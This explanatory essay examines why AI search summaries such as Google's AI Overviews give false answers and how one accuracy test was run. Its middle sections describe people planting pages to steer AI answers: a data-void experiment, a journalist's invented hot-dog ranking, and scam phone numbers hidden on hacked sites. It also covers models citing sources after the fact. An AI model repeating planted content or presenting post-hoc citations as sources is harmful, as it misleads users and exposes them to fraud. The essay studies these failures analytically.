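Suppose a leaflet about a painkiller reads, "Adults can take a second tablet after four hours, unless they have kidney disease." A model with room for one sentence on dosage might shorten this to "Adults can take a second tablet after four hours." The shortened sentence uses only the leaflet's words and is true for most readers, but it is dangerous for people with kidney disease.

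A summary can easily drop an exception because the sentence still makes sense without it. A yes-or-no check for support can miss the omission, since the claim does appear on the page. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a five-level scale for this reason in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search-connected models from five companies. A checker model graded 761,495 of the resulting citations and rated 30.6% of them as misrepresenting the source. In most of these cases the cited page did not contain the claim, and partial distortions such as a lost qualifier were much less common.

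In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models summarize sets of two to ten news articles or conversations, then compared the summaries with a list of the points each document contained. Their software classed up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries as hallucinated. But it counted as a hallucination anything that didn't match a listed point on the requested topic, including true remarks that were off topic or too general to be useful. The researchers then read more than 700 points themselves, all from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, misrepresented details made up 9% to 37% of a model's errors, and fabrications no more than 9%. A typical misrepresentation turned one person's opinion into a general claim.

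Checking a draft summary against its source pages, and correcting or deleting what doesn't match, can also remove accurate statements. When Agnoli and colleagues compared their checking software with human coders on 100 statements, it accepted only three that the coders considered unsupported, but it rejected 16 that they considered supported, all of which would be lost if every rejected statement were deleted. Belem and colleagues tried several simple filters on finished summaries, which cut hallucinated content by at most 7 percentage points and removed up to 6% of the relevant information. Keeping every exception also makes a summary longer, which is a drawback because people read summaries for their shortness.

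### Old and new facts in one sentence

Suppose a 2023 newspaper article reports that a swimming pool charges £4 and closes at 10 p.m. The pool's website now lists £6 and 8 p.m. A model that draws on both might write, "Entry costs £4 and the pool closes at 8 p.m." Each page was right when it appeared, but the pool has never had that price and that closing time together.

Old facts can also come from the model's training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as football transfers, company finances and drug labels. In one test, they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing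 an outdated article on PayPal's website.

When Luna used its own web search, it answered from search snippets alone 53.6% of the time. The researchers then gave Luna and six setups of freely downloadable models the same ten search results for each fact. Answers written without opening a page were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Among the downloadable models, the gap was wider for sports facts, at 20.2% versus 2.1%.

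Models may have opened pages for the easier questions, so these figures don't prove that reading the page prevents the error. The researchers tested this more directly by putting the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for 50 sports claims. Google's Gemma 4 31B had accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, but never did when given the page. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49. In the cases where Qwen still failed, the researchers found that the page had influenced its internal layers. The player's current club ranked ahead for a while, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

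Search still raised the models' accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, on facts chosen because they had changed. The result matters for AI Overviews because Google says it passes snippets from the ranked pages to its model, although those may be longer than the ones in this experiment. Opening whole pages takes more time and computing power on every search. Repeating the question after each page the model opened takes less of both, and it corrected 41 of 157 failed answers when the model had to find the one outdated line in a fact sheet.

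### Two people with the same name

Suppose two surveyors are called Helen Marsh. One works in Bristol and won an award in 2021, and the other worked in Leeds and lost her license in 2023. Someone searches for "Helen Marsh surveyor", and the system retrieves accurate pages about both women because the words match. The model then writes one paragraph: "Helen Marsh is an award-winning surveyor in Bristol. She lost her license in 2023." The word "she" wrongly refers to the Bristol surveyor, when it was the Leeds surveyor who lost her license.

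*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this entity conflation and links it to two German court rulings. The error is hard to catch by checking one sentence at a time, because a page about a surveyor named Helen Marsh does report the lost license. The checker would first have to work out which Helen Marsh each page is about.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, gives the example of someone asking what sport Mia plays. The retrieved text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The researchers count this as enough information, because a model can answer for either woman. A good summary would describe both and let the reader choose, since they usually know which one they meant.

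That works only if the pages contain enough detail to separate the two. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* describes a 2026 test in which software gathered such details about Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek diplomat who shares his name with a physicist. The software separated the two men by middle initial, birthplace, education and career, and kept every page about the physicist out of its final set. But this took 20 rounds of searching and 245 results for one man, which is a lot for a summary that has to appear almost immediately.

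*ADAM* (2025) proposes looking people up in a database before writing, which should be quicker. This only helps with people who have an entry, though, and a surveyor in Bristol probably doesn't. Google could also withhold summaries about private individuals, but then people looking for a local dentist or builder would lose the correct summaries too.

### Gaps filled from memory

Suppose someone asks when a small museum opened, and the pages give its address and prices but no opening year. A careful answer would be that the pages don't give the year. The model might instead write "The museum opened in 1987", a plausible year for a museum of that kind.

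*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. This works well for things that follow a pattern, such as spelling. A museum's opening year follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen it cannot work it out.

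Their proof starts from the idea that writing only true sentences is at least as hard as telling true sentences from false ones. Any model that writes can also be used as a judge, by counting a sentence as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the judge makes mistakes, the writer must make them too. With some small correction terms, the relationship is:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in judging

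A model cannot avoid misjudging some facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

A model could avoid all of this by answering "I don't know", and the second stage of training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

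"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a 90% threshold, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by guessing (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. Models trained this way would answer fewer questions, and a developer who adopted the method alone would score worse on existing tests.

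Search reduces guessing but doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than no answer whenever the search fails to find the information. This argument explains why models tend to guess, but not how strong the tendency is in AI Overviews. Google says it rewards AI Mode for statements that the retrieved material supports, which should discourage guessing.

Models sometimes rely on memory even when the answer is on the page. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured this by changing a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact instead of the altered one had answered from memory. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also depended on the size of the change. For the two models tested with dates moved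 by only two to five years, it was 4.6% and 8.5%.

The remembered date was often the true one, so these figures are not error rates. Relying on the remembered date does cause an error when the page is current and the memory is old. All six models are small by commercial standards, so the figures can't be applied to Google's. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave a more useful answer, which included the altered date, the date it remembered, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. A summary that showed such conflicts would be longer and less tidy, but readers would know there was something to check.

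### Pages that only partly answer the question

Joren and colleagues found that a relevant page doesn't always make a wrong answer less likely. They call retrieved text "sufficient" if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient text with a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is relevant but not sufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

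Joren and colleagues tested several models on three sets of questions, with and without retrieved text. A version of Gemini, which had agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 examples, rated whether the text was enough to answer each question. Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

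Insufficient text could greatly increase the number of wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly when the text was insufficient. Part of that increase may be due to harder questions, because questions for which a search finds too little are probably not typical. The researchers suspect that having any text makes a model more confident. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

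This could especially affect AI Overviews, because query fan-out brings in pages that answer related questions. Adding more text doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) notes that longer retrieved text also contains more irrelevant material, which makes the answers worse.

If a system declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient, it would lose many correct answers. The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, either because they already knew the answer or because the text supplied a missing piece. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score was too low. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. The operator has to choose how many fewer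 questions to answer in exchange for higher accuracy. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well. The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined, and one also gave fewer correct answers.

Another option is to keep searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product for businesses that breaks a question into parts and searches repeatedly until it has enough text. Each extra search takes time, which an employee researching a project may accept more readily than someone glancing at a results page.

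### Explaining a saying that doesn't exist

In April 2025, people discovered that they could make up an idiom, search for its meaning and get an AI Overview that explained it as if it were real. Suppose someone enters "never butter a sleeping horse meaning". The search finds accurate pages about "let sleeping dogs lie" and other animal proverbs. The model combines these to explain that the saying warns against disturbing a calm situation. That is a reasonable interpretation of the words, but nobody uses the saying.

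Much of the error comes from the question, which implies that the made-up saying exists. No page contradicts this, because people don't write pages saying that a phrase is not an idiom. Even if every retrieved page is accurate and relevant, the model has no source showing that the saying is made up.

Belem and colleagues ran a similar experiment. In 250 cases, they asked models to summarize what a set of documents contained on a topic that fitted the general theme but wasn't covered in any of them. They also told the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant, an instruction that someone typing an idiom into Google doesn't give. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining 71% of the time on news articles. Most models declined less often as the number of documents grew.

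For made-up sayings, the simplest remedy is to show no overview. Google had improved its detection of nonsensical queries a year earlier, but a query about an invented idiom looks like an ordinary question about language. A stricter filter would also block real sayings that few people have written about, such as one known only in a single valley, and people most need to look those up. The summary could instead include a notice that the search found no record of the phrase, followed by a possible meaning. It would sometimes be wrong about a rare but real saying, but the reader would know that the explanation was a guess.

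### Links added after the text

Suppose a model wrongly writes from memory that a bridge opened in 1934. The system then looks for a page to cite and finds an accurate history of the bridge, which mentions that its designer died in 1934. The bridge's name and the year both match, so the system attaches the link, which makes the model's guess look like a sourced fact.

According to Google, the model cites pages that support what it has already written, so at least some links in AI Overviews seem to be added after the text. Models can also do something similar while writing, by answering from memory and then citing a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such links create "a misleading facade of credibility", particularly in law and medicine.

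Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to cite its sources. They copied a few words that the model had written with a citation into another retrieved passage, which it had not cited, and asked the question again. When the same words reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time, compared with 12% when they had pasted the words into a random document.

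*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with stricter counting and a much smaller model. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead. The model switched its citation in this way for 14.0% of claims on the type of question Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 2.9% on questions answered from ordinary web pages.

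The 57% is therefore not a general rate. The test also has a weakness, because the doctored passage contains part of the claim, so citing it is careless rather than absurd. Still, four pasted words should not outweigh an article that answers the question. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models given extra training that rewarded correct answers, and found no improvement in their citations. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

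Readers can't rely on missing citations to spot claims that came from a model's memory. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

Adding links afterwards has advantages too. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four sets of questions and claims. Human reviewers rated 78% of answers as correct when the system added or checked the citations afterwards, and 69% when the model cited as it wrote. An answer counted as correct only if the evidence supported every claim in it. When the task was to verify single claims, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found fewer of the relevant sources (27% against 74%). A second pass can help if it is allowed to reject sentences as well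 as find links for them. It also takes extra computing, as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes, although Saxena and colleagues found that the more elaborate methods of citing while writing were slower still.

Identifying which sentences to reject is difficult. Abbas and colleagues tested standard support-checking software on their altered passages, and it did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or the text. Comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the passages worked better, but not well enough to use. If 8 of every 100 claims came from memory, and a detector flagged 6 of those along with a quarter of the other 92, it would flag 29 claims, 23 of which came from the pages.

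## How joking, mistaken or planted pages enter a summary

A summary can also be false because it accurately repeats a false page. The page may be an honest mistake, a deliberate deception, or a joke, as with the answers about glue and rocks. Checking the summary against its sources won't catch the error, because a cited page does make the claim.

### Searches with few serious pages

A false page gets into a summary most easily through a data void, a topic that few pages cover. If a hundred websites give the height of a famous mountain and one gets it wrong, a search will return mostly correct figures, which the model can compare with the wrong one. But if the only page about a small hill is by a hobbyist who misread the map, the model has no other figure to compare. Ranking doesn't help much, since it can only put the best of the available pages first.

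Some data voids arise by themselves, as when people search for news of a mass shooting before reporters have confirmed anything. People create others deliberately. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give the example of someone who invents a supplement called Ulvexa and recommends it in a forum for parents. A parent who then asks an AI system whether Ulvexa is safe for children may get a confident answer with a handful of links, all to pages by the person promoting it.

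The researchers tested this on 56 topics with little reliable coverage. They published one page on each, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The page turned up in 31% of the answers. Nearly all of these used its content and linked to it, and the rest did only one of the two. Leaving out the pages on the least visible websites raised the rate to 42.3%. The systems attached a warning to only 26.8% of the content they used, so about 22% of all answers repeated content from a planted page without a warning. Skeptical questions helped slightly. The researchers found no large difference between the three systems, though they could not rule out smaller ones.

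These rates apply to people who have already come across the planted name or idea and search for it. The experiment didn't cover broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. It tested chatbots, whereas Google says it tries to withhold AI Overviews when it detects a data void.

Researchers disagree about how much deliberate effort lies behind such errors. Some chatbots have cited websites linked to the Kremlin, and one explanation is that Russia floods the web with pages to influence the models. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found little evidence for this and argued that gaps in credible information can explain the citations. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes campaigns that spread a story across fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up. Both explanations could be right, since repetition should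 work best where no reliable source has covered the subject. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues suggests that a single page can be enough in such a gap.

False pages may also be written by another language model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about 16% of the sources that AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. The audit didn't measure whether those pages were accurate, and many may be. But if a model makes up a claim and someone publishes it, a later summary can repeat the claim and cite that page, so the claim counts as supported.

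### What the reader no longer sees

Merging several pages into one text hides who published them and other clues to their reliability. In a list of ordinary results, a headline may show that a page is a joke, and a date may show that a forum comment is ten years old. A summary puts everything into the same neutral prose, so a sarcastic remark reads like advice. Guerra and colleagues point out that an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable site, is a warning sign, and that an AI answer hides it.

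The summary usually still has links, so a careful reader can recover some of this with effort. Kendra Pierre-Louis, host of the Scientific American podcast episode *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, said that even after following a link she often could not find where the information came from.

Google could restore some of the missing context by naming the source in the sentence. Readers could discount the claim at once if it read, "According to a post on his own website, he is the champion." This would be clumsy in a sentence that combines five pages, but it is most useful when the answer rests on one page and needs only one name.

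### The hot dog champion

The guest on that podcast was Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC. In early 2026 he published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their hot-dog eating. He invented a contest in South Dakota, put himself first, and filled the list with made-up people and real reporters who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked.

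Germain also wrote about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during the recording, an AI Overview described a sergeant in Portland who used hoops to direct traffic and an officer in Miami who kept three spinning. Germain had made up both officers. A visitor to his website would at least have seen that the article was by a journalist with no obvious connection to either police force.

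Almost nobody would make these searches without having heard of the joke, so the test shows only that the method can work. Germain said he had also found companies using it on serious subjects. One AI answer about a medical product relied on a fake study that a company had put online. He also cited research in which roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Such a ranking may be accurate, but most readers would trust it less if they knew who wrote it.

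Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take the title with an article that ranked her first. Germain thought the main reason was that his claim had by then appeared on the BBC's website and several blogs, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If so, debunking a false claim can help to establish it. But the coverage also gave ChatGPT the information it needed to identify the joke. When Gizmodo pressed it, ChatGPT traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to both Germain's post and the follow-ups.

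On May 15, Google added attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" to the definition of spam in its search policies. Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, connects the change to the BBC's investigation. PPC Land notes that the change introduced no new rules, and Google said it was already enforcing the existing ones. Sites that break Google's spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies target deception and manipulation, so they offer little protection against a sincere mistake or a joke not meant to fool a search engine.

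### False customer-service numbers

Criminals were posting false customer-service numbers online long before AI summaries existed. They put a number they control on review sites and message boards and claim it belongs to an airline or a bank. If enough pages repeat it, a search engine may show it to someone looking for help.

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the best-documented case involving an AI Overview. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship, so he searched for Royal Caribbean's number and called the one highlighted in the overview. The person who answered knew the shuttle prices and the pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day, two bogus charges appeared on his card. He canceled the card and got the charges reversed.

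The newspaper found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for Disney's cruises and Carnival's Princess line. Google said it had acted on several of the examples and was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said many of the pages ChatGPT had used seemed to be gone, but that its answers could take time to update.

Royal Caribbean has a real number that the system could have found, but some companies have none. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service that offers support only by chat. The customer called a supposed support line and was soon resisting requests to share a screen and approve a payment. Any page that lists a phone number for the company is therefore wrong, and a search for one can return only wrong numbers or pages that don't address the question.

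*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the scammers had begun breaking into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and adding documents with false airline phone numbers. AI Overviews and AI Mode then presented some of these numbers as official. A system that treats a page as reliable because of the site it appears on is vulnerable to this, and the organization that runs the site may not know the page exists.

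Couch-Friedman's main example less clearly involves an AI summary. Marcia Hannon was trying to change a group's flights with Swiss International Air Lines when she called a number from Google and approved a $4,500 charge, which American Express flagged as suspicious. Couch-Friedman writes only that Google "displayed" the number, so it may have come from an ordinary search result.

These cases don't show how often AI answers contain false numbers, or whether those answers deceive more people than ordinary results do. Lily Ray, a search specialist quoted by The Washington Post, thinks Google should not show overviews for these searches at all. But doing only that would send people back to links that have carried the same scams for years. Ray and another analyst, Mike Blumenthal, also suggest taking business numbers only from Google's existing vetted records. This seems better, although small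 firms missing from those records would lose out.

### An alleged impostor and his search results

In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged two men with fraud. Prosecutors allege that one of them met women through dating apps, often posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers football team, and persuaded them to put money into investments that didn't exist (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026). The other allegedly posed as his financial adviser. Investigators have identified 26 victims and payments of about $1.3 million. The law presumes both men innocent.

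Some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document according to which "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the NFL and the team told investigators they had never employed him.

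The word "poisoned" in the headline suggests that he planted pages to fool Google. But according to the court document, his false social media posts were to blame, and he may have written those only for people to see. Either way, the women were trying to check his story against an independent source, and some of them got it back in what looked like Google's words. A list of results from his social media accounts would have been easier to recognize as his own publicity.

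He then seems to have used the error as evidence. REVOLT, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an Instagram video in which he showed viewers an AI Overview that called him a 49ers receiver and said, "That's not me, that's Google."

A private person's invented sports career is another kind of data void. Nobody has published a page saying that he isn't a player, just as nobody has published one saying that a made-up idiom isn't real. A system could still check the team's official roster and treat his absence from it as a reason to doubt the claim.

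It is not known how much of the $1.3 million depended on AI. The alleged fraud began in February 2022, and AI Overviews launched about halfway through it. The men also allegedly used faked bank balances and staged video calls. The prosecutors' press release doesn't mention AI, and the court document mentions AI alongside search engines.

### One side of a debate

Some summaries present false claims as reasonable opinions. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian center that studies automated decision-making, looked for this in searches about two conspiracy theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a secret program to alter the weather or climate. The other is that "15-minute cities", planned so that residents can reach most of what they need within a short trip, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control people.

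For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) wrote two types of query for each topic, drawing on online forums and Google Trends. One type was neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and the other included words a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation". They collected the first page of Google results for a week in January 2026 and compared the overviews, the pages linked in them, and the ordinary results.

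Most overviews for the loaded queries rejected the conspiracy theory, but often with little more than the word "misinformation". On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One explained reasonably accurately how such cities might use smart technology, then added that "the control aspect is where critics focus their backlash" without saying whether the critics were right.

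This is harder to judge than a false phone number. The sentence about critics is true, and some people have reasonable worries about surveillance in cities, so another coder might have classed the example as fair reporting. The researchers' article also doesn't give the number of overviews behind the 12.5%, which is one in eight and could rest on a small sample. The figure is good evidence that the problem occurs on this topic, but it shouldn't be applied to conspiracy theories in general.

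Overviews about chemtrails rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. It dates from the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic results after researchers criticized them in 2015. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, so there has been less time for rebuttals to appear or for Google to intervene. Results for chemtrails were less favorable at an earlier stage of the project. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) reports that the overviews usually didn't explicitly challenge conspiracist beliefs. Google may have improved the overviews since then, or the queries and coding may have changed.

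The ordinary results for the loaded searches also included links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Kasianenko and colleagues don't give a percentage for these, so we can't tell from their article whether overviews are worse. Overviews did tend to draw on more commercial pages, and one linked to an Amazon listing for a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. Google told The Conversation, a site where academics write about their research, that overviews, like traditional search, try to match web content to the words in the query. This helps explain the results, since someone who searches with believers' terms is more likely to get pages that use them.

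### Telling a bad source from bad writing

In 2024, a man found a supposed Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot said it was, but it belonged to a scammer. Willison (2024) calls the answer "a total hallucination". Rivlin's number came from pages that scammers had written. The two men had much the same experience, but preventing these errors requires a better model in the first case and better sources in the second.

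If companies published the retrieved text alongside the answer, outsiders could check whether the false claim appears in it. This would usually show whether the error came from a source, which the company should then stop using, or from the model. The links that Google shows now are a poor substitute because they may not match the text the model received.

Some cases would remain difficult, such as a summary that merges two people with the same name. A model can also repeat a false claim that it learned in training and that also appears in a passage, so the company would need to fix more than the source.

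Publishing the passages could also help people who plant pages, because they could see which of their texts had reached the model. Guerra and colleagues reported a similar risk to OpenAI as a vulnerability after noticing that ChatGPT's interface revealed its detailed internal search queries. Companies could instead store the passages and release them to researchers and to people who report an error. That would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't help someone deciding whether to call a phone number shown in a summary.

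## Testing summaries with questions that have known answers

The simplest way to measure how often AI summaries are wrong is to ask questions with agreed answers and count the wrong replies. The best-known test of this kind, which The New York Times reported in April 2026, found that Google's AI Overviews were right about nine times out of ten. Other outlets applied the error rate of roughly 10% to all Google searches and estimated hundreds of billions of wrong answers a year. Google objected to the questions used in the test.

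### SimpleQA

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 that OpenAI released in 2024 to test language models on facts. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid trainers wrote short questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time. Examples include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on what date the US recording industry certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* as Gold (October 23, 2018). A second trainer then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped any question for which the two answers differed.

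They also made the set hard on purpose. The trainer kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished set correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, but it declined far more questions and so gave fewer wrong answers.

SimpleQA questions are easier for an AI Overview than for a model working from memory, because an AI Overview can look up the answers. The trainers used Wikipedia as one of their sources for about four in five of the questions. A high score therefore mainly shows that the system can find an obscure fact and copy it correctly, which is reasonable to expect of a search engine.

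An agreed answer makes marking quick and leaves little room for argument, but the method checks only that answer. An overview that gave the right date for *Cry Pretty* and added a wrong sales figure would pass. Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones.

### The Oumi analysis

The Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to run the test. Webb (2026) explains the procedure in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software entered each question into Google, expanded the overview if one appeared, and took a screenshot. Another program converted the image to text, and Oumi collected the passages the overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the agreed answer. Oumi's own checker model, HallOumi++, judged whether the linked passages supported each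 claim.

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with questions that have known answers in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews, although news reports usually give the size of the test as 4,326 searches. It set aside searches that produced no overview, and overviews with a link that didn't lead to a specific passage its software could find. About 137 of the 1,609 overviews, or 9%, gave the wrong answer. Chance would shift that percentage by only about 1.4 points either way. The selection is a bigger concern, because overviews that link to an exact passage may be more or less accurate than the rest.

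Of the same 1,609 overviews, 630 (39%) were right and had support for every claim. Another 842 (52%) were right but contained at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim can be true, so Webb goes too far in calling only the first group "trustworthy" and describing unsupported claims as hallucinations. Oumi compared each claim only with the linked passages and the pages' titles and addresses, so the support may have been elsewhere on the page. Webb acknowledges that Google may give its model text that Oumi didn't see.

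To compare the two versions of Gemini fairly, Oumi looked at the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both rounds:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

These are percentages of all 158 overviews. Among the correct ones alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%, an increase too large to attribute to chance even with so few questions. Wrong answers fell by about eight overviews, which could be chance, although they also fell in the full rounds.

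The February overviews were more likely than earlier ones to get the main answer right, but also more likely to include claims that were missing from the passages they linked to. Webb suggests that newer models, which reason before they answer, may hallucinate more. Gemini 3 may also add more detail around the answer, which would leave more claims that could lack support, or Google may now link to shorter passages, which would support fewer claims. Oumi's figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

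### How much Google's objections matter

A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers.

The complaint that some of the reference answers are wrong is correct, and the effect of these errors can be estimated. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third trainer and examined every disagreement. They found real faults in 2.8% of them, such as reputable sources that contradict each other or a question with more than one right answer, and estimated an overall fault rate of around 3%.

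If Google answered every faulty question well and Oumi marked all those answers wrong, the true error rate would be about 6% rather than 9%. The difference could not be larger unless faulty questions were unusually common among the ones Oumi could assess. It is probably smaller, because an overview may give the same answer as the trainers even when another answer is equally good. Webb notes that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on the two versions and asks whether Google's product really needs testing on Google's questions. But removing faulty questions improves a test regardless of who removes them, and Oumi could have reported both results.

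The objection about typical searches is harder to settle. SimpleQA should be more difficult than everyday searches, because few people look up facts as obscure as who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award, and the trainers selected questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. But the trainers also excluded every question with a changing or disputed answer, which removes most news and a lot of medical advice. The 9% error rate could be too low for those subjects. Google's preferred alternative doesn't resolve the objection, since its questions come from the same set and are just as obscure.

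Some critics of the analysis asked how one AI can judge another. This matters little for the 91% figure, because GPT-5 was given the agreed answer and only had to check whether the overview matched it. When Wei and colleagues read 300 replies that an earlier OpenAI model had graded in this way, they disagreed with two of the grades. Overviews are longer than many of those replies, so GPT-5 may have made mistakes more often. Even so, if it marked 1% of the correct overviews as wrong, that would account for about 15 of the 137 errors, and correcting them would lower the error rate by less than one point.

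Judging support is much harder, because the checker has to read several passages and decide whether they imply a claim. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate. The software that Agnoli and colleagues used on health overviews did worse, mostly because it rejected supported statements. The finding that about half of overviews were right but not fully supported is therefore much less certain than the finding that 9% were wrong.

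Overviews probably gave a wrong main answer to between 5% and 9% of these questions in February, allowing for faulty questions and some misgrading. The share with any false statement must be at least as high, and could be higher because Oumi didn't check the surrounding facts. Google has changed the model again since then, so the current rate may be different.

### From 9% to 225 billion

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land. If half of them produce an overview, and 9% of those overviews are wrong, the total is:

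5 trillion × 0.5 × 0.09 = 225 billion wrong answers a year

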